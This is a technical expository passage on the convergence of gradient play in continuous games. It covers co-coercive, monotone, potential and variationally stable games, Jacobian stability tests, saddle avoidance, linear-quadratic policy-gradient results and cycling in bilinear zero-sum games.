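Chandak and colleagues motivate these noise models with electricity markets, where prices spike and demand is persistent, and with wireless networks. They simulated 12 wireless links, each dividing its power between four channels, with interference weak enough to make the game strongly monotone. As the theory predicts, heavier tails and longer memory slowed gradient play. When the tails were so heavy that no p above 1 met the condition, play didn't appear to converge. The simulations projected strategies onto a power budget, whereas the theorems assume unconstrained strategies.

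### Co-coercivity

A strongly monotone game has only one equilibrium. Co-coercivity is a weaker condition that allows many. It requires, for some λ > 0,

⟨v(x′) − v(x), x′ − x⟩ ≤ −λ‖v(x′) − v(x)‖².

The right-hand side now depends on how much v changes, so there can be directions in which v stays constant and the dynamics don't bring strategy profiles closer together. A strongly monotone game with an L-Lipschitz v is co-coercive, with λ = μ/L².

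One example in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games* (Chandak, Tamizholi and Bambos, 2026) is the running example with a = b = −1. Here v = (−s, −s), where s = x1 + x2, and every point on the line x1 + x2 = 0 is an equilibrium. Each step multiplies s by 1 − 2γ and leaves x1 − x2 unchanged. Players who start at (3, 1) therefore end up at (1, −1), and other starting points generally lead to a different equilibrium.

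With exact gradients, we can reuse the calculation for strong monotonicity. If v(e) = 0, one step from x reduces the squared distance to e by at least γ(2λ − γ)‖v(x)‖². So if γ < 2λ, no step takes the players further from any equilibrium, and the reductions total at most the initial squared distance. Therefore v(x) tends to zero and play converges to one of the equilibria. Steps this small also never increase the length of v, so ‖v(x)‖² falls at least as fast as 1/k, where k is the number of steps.

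Noise makes this harder because nothing corrects errors along the set of equilibria. Earlier results for the strategies actually played assumed that the noise disappears as play approaches equilibrium, which is often unrealistic. Chandak and colleagues drop that assumption and prove that after t rounds the expected value of ‖v(x)‖² is at most of order

log(t)/t^(1/3).

They describe this as the first bound of its kind for co-coercive games. It requires the following:

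- Players can choose any real vectors, and at least one equilibrium exists.
- The errors average to zero given the past. Their variance can stay positive at equilibrium and can even grow in proportion to 1 plus the squared size of the strategies.
- The step in round t is 1/(t + T0)^(2/3), where T0 is a large enough constant.

They also prove that play converges with probability 1 to the set of equilibria for other exponents between 1/2 and 1. An exponent of 2/3 gives the best bound because larger steps let in more noise and smaller steps make slower progress.

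The guarantee is weak in practical terms. Reducing the bound by a factor of 10 takes over 1,000 times as many rounds, compared with 10 times as many for the squared distance in a strongly monotone game. The bound is also on the size of v, which can be small far from any equilibrium if payoffs are nearly flat. But play can converge much faster than the bound implies. In the game with a = b = −1 and noise of constant variance, the expected value of ‖v(x)‖² falls in proportion to the step size, which shrinks like t^(−2/3). The noise also affects which equilibrium the players reach, because it keeps changing x1 − x2 until the steps become too small to matter.

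### Strict and mere monotonicity

Strict monotonicity only requires the inner product to be negative for different profiles, with no minimum size. The distance proof still gives convergence in continuous time if an equilibrium exists. But no fixed step has to work, as this example shows:

u1 = −x1⁴/4 − x1x2

u2 = −x2⁴/4 + x1x2.

Here v = (−x1³ − x2, x1 − x2³). The cubic terms pull the players towards the origin, and the linear terms make them circle it. Near the origin the pull is far weaker than the rotation. In continuous time the players still converge to the origin, but their distance from it falls only like 1/√t. With a fixed step size γ, each step follows a tangent, which moves the players outward. This outward drift balances the pull at a distance of about √(2γ/3), so at γ = 0.1 the players end up circling at about 0.26 from the equilibrium. With shrinking steps, they converge to it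 if the strategy sets are bounded.

If a game is monotone but not strictly monotone, the inner product can be zero for two different profiles, and plain gradient play is not guaranteed to converge. In the bilinear zero-sum game from the first section, every step moves the players further from the equilibrium (discussed in a later section).

| Condition | Requirement on ⟨v(x′) − v(x), x′ − x⟩ | Gradient play with exact gradients |
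|---|---|---|
| Strong monotonicity | At most −μ‖x′ − x‖² | Converges geometrically for steps below 2μ/L² |
| Co-coercivity | At most −λ‖v(x′) − v(x)‖² | Converges for steps below 2λ, if an equilibrium exists |
| Strict monotonicity | Negative unless x′ = x | Converges in continuous time, but may not with a fixed step |
| Mere monotonicity | Never positive | No guarantee |

In the table, strong monotonicity with a Lipschitz v implies all the other conditions, and each of those implies monotonicity. Neither co-coercivity nor strict monotonicity implies the other. The game with a line of equilibria is co-coercive but not strictly monotone, and the game with cubic terms is strictly monotone but not co-coercive. Each condition also has a weighted version, which uses weighted distances and inner products throughout. For example, the game with a = 4 and b = 0.1 is strongly monotone in the weighted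 sense.

### Contraction and weak interaction

Under strong monotonicity, the distance between any two continuous-time paths of the same game also shrinks at least as fast as e^(−μt). A system is called contracting if the distance between any two of its paths shrinks exponentially under some metric.

Contraction is useful when the game changes. If the equilibrium drifts at speed at most s and the dynamics contract at rate c, the players eventually lag behind it by no more than s/c. Ordinary convergence to a fixed equilibrium gives no such bound.

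Gokhale, Davydov and Bullo (2023), in *Contractivity of Distributed Optimization and Nash Seeking Dynamics*, give a test for contraction that needs only rough knowledge of the payoffs. It uses a lower bound μi on how sharply each player i's payoff curves downwards in its own strategy, and an upper bound ℓij on how fast the slope of that payoff in i's strategy changes as another player j's strategy changes. These bounds form a matrix with −μi on the diagonal and ℓij elsewhere. The dynamics contract if all the matrix's eigenvalues have negative real parts, which is always true when, for every player i, μi exceeds the sum of ℓij over the other players j.

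In the running example, the matrix has rows (−1, |a|) and (|b|, −1), so the test requires |ab| < 1. This is stricter than Rosen's ab < 1 because the bounds use absolute values. The balanced chase, with a = −2 and b = 2, fails the test even though it converges. Gokhale and colleagues prove that their test is equivalent to a similar one for best-response dynamics, and simultaneous best responses in this example converge under the same condition, |ab| < 1. In games that pass the test, players therefore affect each other weakly enough for both gradient learning and best responses to converge. Every such game also meets Rosen's condition, with weights given by their proof.

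Gradient play can converge even in a game that fails this test, such as the four-player effort game in the previous section. Each player's own curvature is 1, but the other three players each change that player's slope at a rate of 1/2, for a total of 3/2, so the game fails. The eigenvalues of J are −1/2 and −5/2, however, so the game is strongly monotone and gradient play converges if the steps are small enough.

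### Potential games

In a potential game, where v is the gradient of a function f, gradient play can increase f even without monotonicity. In continuous time, f rises at the rate ‖v(x)‖². With finite steps, f rises if v is L-Lipschitz and the step size γ is less than 2/L, until play reaches a point where no player can improve to first order. If each player's payoff is concave in their own strategy, that point is a Nash equilibrium.

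In the effort game, L is 5/2, so the step size limit is 0.8, just below the step of 1 that corresponds to simultaneous best responses. For mild attraction, the exact limit is 4/3, whereas the general formula 2μ/L² gave 0.44.

A potential game may have more than one equilibrium. For example, with strong attraction (a = b = 2) and both strategies restricted to [−1, 1], the potential is −x1²/2 − x2²/2 + 2x1x2, which has a saddle at the origin and is highest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). All three points are equilibria. Play converges to (1, 1) if x1 + x2 is positive at the start and to (−1, −1) if it is negative. It converges to the origin only if x1 + x2 starts at exactly zero.

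A potential game with a concave potential f can also satisfy the monotonicity conditions. A concave f with an L-Lipschitz gradient makes the game co-coercive with λ = 1/L, and a strongly concave f makes it strongly monotone. When f is smooth and concave, the equilibria are exactly its maximisers.

Without smoothness, a strictly concave shared payoff can have equilibria other than its maximum. Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić (2026), in *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization*, give an example where both players receive 5 − |x1 + x2| − 0.1(x1² + x2²). This payoff is strictly concave and has its only maximum at the origin, but (4, −4) is also an equilibrium. A player who moves towards zero alone loses 1 per unit from the kink in |x1 + x2| and gains only 0.8 from the squared term, so the players can improve only by moving together.

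Krishnan K.S. and colleagues mainly study games where player i receives aᵢ times a benefit that everyone shares, plus a private term that depends only on its own strategy. These are weighted potential games, because when a player changes its own strategy, its payoff changes by aᵢ times the change in a common function. To deal with multiple equilibria, they add a small, strongly concave term to the shared benefit, which leaves the common function with exactly one maximiser. In the game with a = b = −1, for example, subtracting a small multiple of x₁² + x₂² from both payoffs leaves the origin as the only equilibrium. They prove that if the payoffs are smooth, gradient play converges to the new equilibrium. There, the most any player could gain in the original game by changing only its own strategy is bounded by a small amount proportional to the size of the added term.

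The proof infers that the game is strictly monotone because each payoff is strictly concave, which isn't a valid inference in general. Strong attraction has payoffs that are strictly concave in each player's own strategy, but it isn't monotone. The conclusion still holds because the common function is strictly concave in all the strategies together, so Rosen's condition is satisfied with weights 1/ai.

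### Variational stability

The distance proof only ever compares x with the equilibrium e, whereas monotonicity restricts every pair of profiles. Mertikopoulos and Zhou build a weaker condition from the part that the proof uses. An equilibrium e is variationally stable if

⟨v(x), x − e⟩ ≤ 0

for every x near e, with equality only at e itself. If this holds for every allowed x, e is globally variationally stable, and it is then the game's only Nash equilibrium. The condition means that v always has a positive component towards e.

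A game can have a globally variationally stable equilibrium without being monotone. The simplest case is a one-player version of one of their examples, in which the player picks x from [0, 1] and receives 1 − √(1 + x). The slope is negative everywhere, so the player moves to 0, which is globally variationally stable. But the slope rises from −0.5 at 0 to about −0.35 at 1, so the payoff is convex and the game isn't monotone.

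A bidding game analysed by Altman and colleagues shows the difference between players who do interact. Two players submit bids x1 and x2 for a divisible good, receive shares in proportion to their bids, and pay what they bid. If each values the whole good at 1, player 1's payoff is x1/(x1 + x2) − x1. The only equilibrium is (1/4, 1/4). Altman and colleagues show that Rosen's Jacobian test fails for every choice of weights, and they develop a more general condition to prove uniqueness in games of this kind. The failure, however, comes from the edges. When one bid is zero, the other player already gets everything, so changing its bid doesn't change its slope. If S is the sum of the bids, the inner product of v(x) with x − e is

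2x1x2/S² − S − 1/(4S) + 1/2.

The first term is at most 1/2, so the whole expression is at most 1 − S − 1/(4S). This is never positive, and both steps are equalities only at (1/4, 1/4), so the equilibrium is globally variationally stable. Requiring a small minimum bid would also remove the edges and let the game pass Rosen's test with equal weights.

The related Minty condition requires ⟨v(x), x − e⟩ ≤ 0 at every allowed x but permits equality away from e. It makes e a Nash equilibrium even if payoffs aren't concave, because if only player i moves away from e, its payoff never rises along the way. But the condition doesn't guarantee that plain gradient play converges. In the bilinear game the inner product is zero everywhere, so the condition holds, yet the players spiral outwards.

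Mertikopoulos and Zhou prove several theorems about variationally stable equilibria when players have noisy gradients. They assume that the strategy sets are compact and convex, and that the errors have bounded variance and average to zero given the past. Their learning rule, known as lazy projection, differs slightly from gradient play at the boundary. Each player keeps a running total of its gradient steps without projecting it, and plays the allowed strategy nearest to that total. The two rules are the same as long as the totals stay inside the strategy sets.

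If v is Lipschitz and the equilibrium is globally variationally stable, play converges to it with probability 1 from any starting point, provided the steps again shrink neither too fast nor too slowly. For steps of 1/k^β, this means 1/2 < β ≤ 1, or 0 < β ≤ 1 if the gradients are exact. These results cover strictly monotone games, as well as games with a concave potential, where play converges to the set of equilibria.

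If the equilibrium is only locally stable, players who start close enough to it and use small enough steps converge with probability as close to 1 as desired. Convergence cannot be guaranteed because an unlucky run of errors can push them out of the region where v points towards e, and they may never return. The next section explains how to recognise locally stable equilibria from J.

The results on speed are more modest. Mertikopoulos and Zhou measure the gap ⟨v(x), e − x⟩, which is zero only at e. If the players know the number of rounds n in advance, they can choose a constant step for which the expected average gap is of order 1/√n. In a strongly monotone game, this implies an average distance to equilibrium of order n^(−1/4). The bound for strongly monotone games with ordinary noise is better because it gives a distance of order n^(−1/2) and applies to the final round.

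Convergence is much faster at a sharp equilibrium, a corner where every allowed move lowers the mover's payoff to first order. The duopoly with a capacity of 2 has one at (2, 2), where both slopes are 3. Mertikopoulos and Zhou prove that if a sharp equilibrium is globally variationally stable, play reaches it in a finite number of rounds and stays there, despite the noise. Lazy projection makes this possible because each firm's running total keeps growing beyond 2, until the remaining noise is too small to bring it back. With ordinary projection, each firm restarts from 2 in every round, so a single error below −3 would still move it away.

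### Checking the conditions

The running example shows how differently the conditions divide up games. The column for weak interaction refers to the test by Gokhale and colleagues.

| a, b | Strictly monotone | Rosen's condition with some weights | Weak interaction | Potential game | Outcome in continuous time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Converges |
| 2, 2 | No | No | No | Yes | Diverges from almost every start |
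| −2, 2 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Converges |
| −4, 1 | No | Yes | No | No | Converges |
| 4, 0.1 | No | Yes | Yes | Only after rescaling payoffs | Converges |
| −1, −1 | No | No | No | Yes | Converges to a point on a line of equilibria |

With quadratic payoffs, J is constant, so the conditions are easy to check. Strong monotonicity holds if the largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2 is negative, and μ is then the absolute value of that eigenvalue. Weights for Rosen's condition can be found by solving a semidefinite programme, a type of convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve. For other payoffs, J varies between strategy profiles and the same weights have to work at every profile, so bounds like those in the weak-interaction test are often the practical option.

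A game's structure can also help guarantee convergence, as in the network games that Parise and Ozdaglar study, where each player's payoff depends on its own strategy and a weighted sum of its neighbours' strategies. Suppose the links are symmetric, each player's own curvature is 1, and its slope falls by K for each unit rise in the neighbours' sum. The game is strongly monotone if K times the absolute value of the most negative eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix is below 1. For four players who are all linked to each other, that eigenvalue is −1, so any K below 1 works. A test based on the matrix's spectral norm, which ignores the eigenvalues' signs, would require K below 1/3. The effort game has K = 1/2, so it passes only the eigenvalue test. For asymmetric networks, they compare a test based on the spectral norm with one based on the largest total influence on any single player,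 and find that some networks pass only the first and others only the second.

When the payoffs are available only as a simulation, we can draw random pairs of profiles and compute the inner product of v(x′) − v(x) with x′ − x. A single positive value proves that the game isn't monotone, while many negative values in a low-dimensional game are reasonable evidence, but not proof, that it is. Variational stability is harder to check in advance because its definition involves an equilibrium that we may not know yet. A common approach is to run the learning rule to find a candidate equilibrium, then test whether v points towards it from other profiles.

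Players usually can't check these conditions, because doing so requires information about everyone's payoffs. The conditions are useful to someone who designs or analyses the game. Gradient play can also converge when none of them holds, as it does in many auctions.

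## Which equilibria attract nearby play and which are avoided

The conditions in the previous section restrict payoffs across a whole game, but the game Jacobian at an equilibrium is usually enough to determine whether play returns there after a small disturbance. Gradient play avoids some Nash equilibria and can settle at points that aren't Nash equilibria.

### Two tests of the same point

Let e be an interior profile where v(e) = 0. Near e, the displacement x − e changes at approximately the rate J(e)(x − e), so its components grow or shrink like exp(λt), where the λ are the eigenvalues of J(e). If every eigenvalue has a negative real part, e is an attractor, and play that starts close enough converges to it exponentially fast. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, almost all nearby paths move away. If the largest real part is exactly zero, whether e attracts nearby play depends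 on higher-order terms.

The test for a Nash equilibrium uses only the diagonal blocks of J. Player i's block contains the second derivatives of ui with respect to player i's own strategy. If v(e) = 0 and all these blocks are negative definite at e, each player is at a strict local maximum of its own payoff given the others' strategies, and e is a differential Nash equilibrium. Mazumdar and colleagues note that in almost all games with smooth payoffs, every local Nash equilibrium is a differential Nash equilibrium.

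The off-diagonal blocks, which describe how players change each other's slopes, affect the eigenvalues but not the second test, so a point can pass either test and fail the other.

If two players each choose one number, e is an attractor when J has a negative trace and a positive determinant. It is a differential Nash equilibrium when both diagonal entries of J are negative.

### A Nash equilibrium that repels play

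When a = b = −2 in the running example, each player wants to be twice as far from zero as the other, on the opposite side. The origin is a pure Nash equilibrium for every a and b, but here J has rows (−1, −2) and (−2, −1), with eigenvalues −3 and 1. The sum x1 + x2 shrinks like exp(−3t), while the difference x1 − x2 grows like exp(t).

Suppose player 1 drifts to 0.01. Player 1 starts to move back, but player 2 moves below zero twice as fast, which soon makes player 1 move up again. With γ = 0.1 and both strategies restricted to [−1, 1], the players reach (1, −1) after 56 rounds. This point is also a Nash equilibrium. There v = (1, −1), so both players would go further if the restriction allowed it.

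This is the strong attraction game from earlier with the direction of x2 reversed, so play goes to (1, −1) if x1 > x2 at the start, to (−1, 1) if x1 < x2, and to the origin only if the two are equal. Both players benefit from avoiding the origin, since each earns 1.5 at either corner and 0 at the origin.

### An attractor that is not a Nash equilibrium

The opposite mismatch occurs in the game

u1 = x1²/4 − 2x1x2

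u2 = −x2² + 2x1x2,

where v = (x1/2 − 2x2, 2x1 − 2x2). If x2 = 0, player 1's payoff is x1²/4, which is lowest at zero. Player 1 could gain by moving in either direction, so the origin isn't even a local Nash equilibrium. But J has rows (1/2, −2) and (2, −2), and its eigenvalues are about −0.75 ± 1.56i, so play spirals into the origin.

Player 2's reactions hold player 1 there. If player 1 moves to 0.1, its slope is 0.05, so it starts to move further out. Player 2's slope is 0.2, so player 2 follows four times as fast. Once x2 exceeds x1/4, player 1's slope becomes negative and player 1 turns back. *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Berard, Gidel and colleagues, 2019) compares this kind of stability to that of a ball on a rotating saddle. The ball would roll off a stationary saddle, but fast enough rotation keeps it at the centre.

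A more far-sighted player 1 might also stay at the origin, because leaving it raises player 1's payoff only until player 2 adjusts. Player 2's best response is x2 = x1, and if player 2 always reaches it, player 1's payoff is −7x1²/4, which is highest at x1 = 0.

The origin therefore attracts play only if player 2 learns fast enough, and it repels play if player 1 learns more than four times as fast as player 2. Chasnov and colleagues prove that when two players each choose one number, any attractor where one player's payoff curves upwards becomes unstable at some ratio of learning rates. Attractors where both payoffs curve downwards remain stable at every ratio, as an earlier section explained.

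### What the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of J do

Any J splits uniquely into a symmetric part S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and an antisymmetric part A = (J − Jᵀ)/2. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, used this split to study learning among neural networks with different objectives. Near e, half the squared distance to e changes at the rate

⟨x − e, J(x − e)⟩ = ⟨x − e, S(x − e)⟩,

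because ⟨y, Ay⟩ = 0 for every vector y. So at any moment S moves play towards e or away from it, while A only turns it.

S has the same diagonal blocks as J. If S is negative definite, so are those blocks, and e is both an attractor and a differential Nash equilibrium. It is also locally variationally stable, because v has a positive component towards e at every other nearby profile.

An attracting differential Nash equilibrium need not be variationally stable, although Mazumdar and colleagues describe the two as equivalent in smooth games. The running example with a = 4 and b = 0.1 is a counterexample. Its origin is an attracting differential Nash equilibrium, yet v points partly away from the origin at (1, 1) and at every smaller positive multiple of (1, 1). The equivalence holds in this game only if we weight the players' distances as Rosen does.

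If S has a positive eigenvalue, A can still make the equilibrium stable. In the game with the non-Nash attractor, S is diagonal with entries 1/2 and −2, and A has rows (0, −2) and (2, 0). Without A, play would escape along the x1 axis. A keeps turning it towards the x2 axis, where the inward pull is four times as strong as the outward push along x1. The eigenvalues of S + A have real part (1/2 − 2)/2 = −3/4, the average of the two rates. If the off-diagonal entries of A were −1/2 and 1/2 instead, the turning would be too slow and play would escape.

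When two players each choose one number, Chasnov and colleagues give an exact condition. Let m be the average of the two diagonal entries of J and h half their difference. Let p be the average of the off-diagonal entries and z half their difference. Then e is an attractor exactly when

m < 0 and m² + z² > h² + p².

Rotation, measured by z, helps an equilibrium attract nearby play, while unequal curvature (h) and the symmetric part of the players' influence on each other (p) hinder it. In the running example m is −1 and h is 0, so the condition for attraction is 1 + z² > p². With a = b = −2, z is 0 and p is −2, so the condition fails and the origin repels play.

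There is no equally simple formula when strategies have several components. Chasnov and colleagues prove that an equilibrium is unstable if the slowest expansion in S is faster than its slowest contraction, and the part of A that connects the expanding and contracting directions is smaller than the average of these two rates.

The results above are for continuous time. With finite steps, rotation also limits the step size, and a later section covers algorithms that use A to correct for the rotation.

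### Zero-sum and potential games

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' effects on each other's slopes are equal and opposite, so they cancel in S, leaving only the players' own curvatures. At a differential Nash equilibrium these are negative definite, so every such equilibrium is an attractor. But an attractor of a zero-sum game need not be a Nash equilibrium. The game with the non-Nash attractor becomes zero-sum if we add x2² to player 1's payoff and −x1²/4 to player 2's, and v stays the same because neither player controls the term added to their own payoff.

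In a potential game J is symmetric, so A is zero. If e is an attractor with negative eigenvalues, then J is negative definite. Its diagonal blocks are therefore negative definite too, so e is a differential Nash equilibrium. Again, a differential Nash equilibrium need not be such an attractor, as in the game with a = b = −2.

| Type of game | Does every differential Nash equilibrium attract nearby play? | Is every attractor with negative real parts a Nash equilibrium, at least locally? |
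|---|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum | Yes | No |
| Potential | No | Yes |
| General | No | No |

Stronger interaction therefore has opposite effects in zero-sum and potential games. Chasnov and colleagues give an example of each, with two-component strategies. The origin becomes an attractor in their zero-sum game once the interaction parameter exceeds √2, and stops being one in their potential game once the parameter exceeds 2√3.

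In a finite game, an equilibrium where every player mixes over all their actions never passes the eigenvalue test. If players choose the probabilities of their actions, each player's expected payoff is linear in its own probabilities, so the diagonal blocks of J are zero. The eigenvalues then add up to zero and can't all have negative real parts. In Matching Pennies, where one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, Bichler and colleagues show play spiralling away from the mixed equilibrium with a step size of 0.05.

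### Why random starts miss saddle points

A strict saddle is a point where v = 0 and J has some eigenvalues with positive real parts and others with negative ones, but none with zero real part. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that gradient play almost never converges to one. They assume:

- Payoffs are twice continuously differentiable, and the norm of J is at most L everywhere.
- Each player uses a fixed step size below 1/L. The step sizes can differ.
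- The set of strategy profiles is open and convex, and no step leaves it.

Under these conditions, the starting points from which play converges to a strict saddle form a set of measure zero. If players choose their starting strategies at random from a continuous distribution, they have zero probability of converging to that equilibrium, even if they start in a tiny ball around it.

The proof uses the stable manifold theorem. Play that converges to a saddle must eventually lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, such as the line x1 = x2 in the game with a = b = −2. With small steps the update is invertible, so the starting points that reach this surface after any given number of rounds form a set of measure zero, and so does the union of these sets. Projection isn't invertible, so the result doesn't cover updates that use it.

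Mazumdar and colleagues show that play still avoids saddles when gradients are noisy and step sizes shrink, provided the noise has some component in every direction and the strategies stay bounded. They also show that in potential games, if play converges from almost every start, it almost surely ends at a local maximum of the potential, which is a local Nash equilibrium.

They also state that every differential Nash equilibrium where J is invertible is either an attractor or a strict saddle. Such an equilibrium can't repel play in all directions, because the trace of J is the sum of the players' own curvatures, which are negative there. But their proof overlooks purely imaginary eigenvalues. In the three-player game from earlier, halving player 3's payoff gives eigenvalues of −2.5 and about ±0.87i, so the origin is neither an attractor nor a strict saddle. Almost any small change to the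 payoffs would remove this borderline case.

### Linear-quadratic games

Mazumdar and colleagues sampled linear-quadratic games, a benchmark for reinforcement learning with several agents, to see how common avoided equilibria are. Two players control a shared system whose state z is a pair of numbers. The next state is Az + B1w1 + B2w2, where w1 and w2 are the players' actions. Each player's cost is quadratic in the state and in its own action. Player i acts by the rule wi = −Ki·z and chooses the two numbers in Ki. Gradient play on these numbers is a form of policy gradient, a method that improves a decision rule by following the gradient of its total reward.

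They fixed B1 = (1, 1) and B2 = (0, 1), and drew each entry of A uniformly between 0 and 1. They varied two of player 2's cost weights, q on the second component of the state and r on its own action. For each setting, they sampled 1,000 matrices A, computed a Nash equilibrium by a separate method, and checked the eigenvalues of J there. They ran the experiment 10 times. Depending on q and r, the equilibrium was a strict saddle in roughly 5% to 25% of the games.

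*Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, a 2019 follow-up by Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, shows that every point where v = 0 in these games is a Nash equilibrium, as long as the starting state varies in all directions. This is because each player faces an ordinary control problem when the other players' rules are fixed, and a zero gradient in that problem implies an optimal rule. Non-Nash attractors therefore can't occur. When the only equilibrium is a strict saddle, policy gradient with small steps fails to converge from almost all initial rules.

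The follow-up simulated two games with avoided equilibria. At the equilibrium, the eigenvalues of J were −10.88, −2.02, 0.06 and 0.21 in the first game, and −9.76, −0.54 and 0.01 ± 0.08i in the second. Players started within 0.25 of the equilibrium and used a step size of 0.05. In both games they moved away and settled into a cycle, and their average strategies didn't match the equilibrium.

The frequencies depend heavily on how the games were sampled, so we can't use them to estimate how often policy gradient fails in real control problems. It is also puzzling that the follow-up found no avoided equilibria when it changed B2 to (b, 1) and varied b between −0.5 and 0.5, with q = 0.01 and r = 0.1. That range includes b = 0, where avoided equilibria appeared in at least 5% of games in the other experiments.

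Some changes to the method or the game restore convergence. *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) proves that three methods converge in the zero-sum case, but all three are nested, with one player optimising inside each step of the other. For general payoffs, *Policy Gradient Methods Find the Nash Equilibrium...* (Hambly, Xu and Yang, 2023) proves that natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient, converges from any starting point if the game has a finite horizon and enough random noise affects the system. The negative result concerns games with an infinite horizon and no noise after the first period, so it is consistent with this proof.

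A third approach is to change the payoffs. Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Search for Non-Cooperative Dynamic Games*, penalise each player for deviating from a reference policy. A large enough penalty weight ρ makes all the eigenvalues stable, but the players then settle at an equilibrium of the altered game, which is generally not an equilibrium of the original game. In one of their examples, a weight of 0.001 was enough, and play ended close to the original game's equilibrium.

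A small weight isn't always the safest choice, though. In the game with a = b = −2, suppose we subtract ρ(xi − ci)²/2 from each player's payoff, where c is the reference and ρ is the weight. The altered equilibrium attracts play if ρ > 1, and at that equilibrium x1 − x2 equals ρ/(ρ − 1) times c1 − c2. Any error in c1 − c2 is therefore multiplied by 11 when ρ = 1.1, but only by 2 when ρ = 2.

Players can use policy iteration instead of policy gradient, repeatedly evaluating their current policies and then improving them. In the experiments in *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for N-player General-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Guan, Salizzoni and colleagues, 2024), policy iteration converged much faster than policy gradient and was less sensitive to the initial policy.

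### The equilibria behind worst-case efficiency bounds

If learners avoid some equilibria, results about a game's worst equilibrium may be too pessimistic. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) make this argument about congestion games in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*. In these games, players choose resources, such as roads, whose costs rise with the number of users. The price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. It is at most 5/2 if each resource's cost is a linear function of its number of users, with nonnegative coefficients.

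One game that reaches this bound has three players, who each choose between a short bundle of two resources and a long bundle of three. For each resource a player uses, their cost rises by the number of players using it. If all three take their short bundles, each has a cost of 2. If all three take their long bundles, the bundles overlap and each has a cost of 5. A player who switched alone would still have a cost of 5, so taking the long bundles is a weak pure Nash equilibrium.

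Let qi be the probability that player i takes the short bundle. Working out the expected costs gives

vi = 2(qj + qk),

where j and k are the other two players. The short bundle is therefore strictly better unless both of the others take the long bundle for certain. At the bad equilibrium, where all three probabilities are zero, J has eigenvalues 4, −2 and −2. Along the directions with eigenvalue −2, at least one probability would have to be negative, so play can't return that way. If all three probabilities start at 0.01, gradient play in continuous time takes everyone to the short bundle by about t = 1.15.

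Piliouras and colleagues prove that the bad equilibrium in this game repels all interior play under any learning rule that steadily lowers the potential (here, the cost version, which players minimise). In their four-player example, the bad equilibrium is a saddle between the efficient equilibrium and even worse states. They also prove that, for a broad family of smooth learning rules, the worst equilibria in these standard examples attract play only from a measure-zero set of starting points.

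These examples depend on exact indifference. If we add a fee of 0.04 to each short bundle, the bad equilibrium becomes strict and attracts nearby play. But if all players start with the same probability of choosing their short bundle, it attracts them only when that probability is below 0.01. Its total cost is still 5/2.04 ≈ 2.45 times the minimum. Piliouras and colleagues acknowledge that small changes can make these equilibria stable, but reply that the region of attraction is negligible. Such a small region is a good reason to doubt that worst-case bounds describe typical outcomes. The bounds remain correct, though, for players who start at a bad equilibrium, perhaps because of past conditions or a convention.

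### Are avoided equilibria still good predictions?

Which equilibria attract nearby play depends on how players choose their strategies. If they know the whole game and expect each other to reason the same way, they can compute an equilibrium and play it immediately. Its stability under gradient play then matters only if something disturbs them and they adjust gradually. An analyst may also compute equilibria that learners would never find. For example, Newton's method, which solves v(x) = 0 directly, reaches the origin in one step for a = b = −2.

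With γ = 0.1, players in that game take 56 rounds to reach a corner if they start with x1 − x2 = 0.01, and about 150 if the difference is only one millionth. For much of that time they are close to the origin, so an observer might conclude that they had settled there.

Mazumdar and colleagues regard non-Nash attractors as undesirable side effects of the algorithm, since some player could do better by deviating. Berard and colleagues disagree in the case of generative adversarial networks, where a generator network produces images and a discriminator network tries to tell them from real ones. They trained several versions on three datasets and found that training settled at stable points that were saddles of the generator's objective, yet the generators performed very well. This is a good argument for accepting such points when the aim is to produce convincing images, but it doesn't apply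 to firms that care about their own profits and may experiment with larger changes.

Experiments with people give some support to using stability to choose between equilibria. *Learning to play Cournot duopoly strategies* (Cox and Walker, 1998) compared duopolies with stable and unstable equilibria, including some with decreasing marginal costs. Decreasing marginal costs reduce the curvature of a firm's profit in its own output, so the firms' influence on each other can outweigh that curvature, as in the game with a = b = −2. After a few periods, the subjects played stable interior equilibria but not unstable ones. But they didn't play stable equilibria on the boundary either, and their play out of equilibrium didn't match the learning models tested.

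Cournot markets in other experiments converged even when simultaneous best response was unstable in theory. Gradual adjustment could explain this, because continuous-time gradient play converges in every linear Cournot market.

*Testing the TASP* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2010) reports an experiment on games whose mixed equilibria were stable or unstable under learning rules other than gradient learning. Learning theory predicted that subjects in the unstable games would abandon one strategy, labelled "Dumb", and that higher payoffs would increase instability. With high payoffs and an unstable equilibrium, subjects chose Dumb less often and played further from the Nash equilibrium than in the other treatments, but they never came close to abandoning Dumb.

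## Cycling, and the updates that stop it

Rotation can help an equilibrium attract nearby play, but rotation with no inward pull makes the players cycle. The standard example is the bilinear zero-sum game from the first section, where player 1 minimises x1x2, player 2 maximises it, and v(x) = (−x2, x1). Its only equilibrium is the origin.

In continuous time, the players circle the origin forever at their starting distance, because v is always perpendicular to the line from their position to the origin. Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) compare this to a physical system that conserves energy in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*. They show that if J is antisymmetric everywhere, the length of v stays constant along the players' path.

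### Three ways to take a step

If the players move simultaneously with step size γ, they go from (x1, x2) to (x1 − γx2, x2 + γx1). The new squared distance is

(x1 − γx2)² + (x2 + γx1)² = (1 + γ²)(x1² + x2²).

The players therefore spiral outwards for every γ. Shrinking the steps doesn't bring them back. With a step of 1/k in round k, the distance levels off at about 1.92 times its initial value, and the players keep circling there more and more slowly. *Primal Methods for Constrained Variational Inequalities* (2026) proves a similar result when the pair (x1, x2) must stay in a disk of radius 1. Projection moves only points that have left the disk, and it moves them to the edge, so no schedule of steps brings the players closer to the centre.

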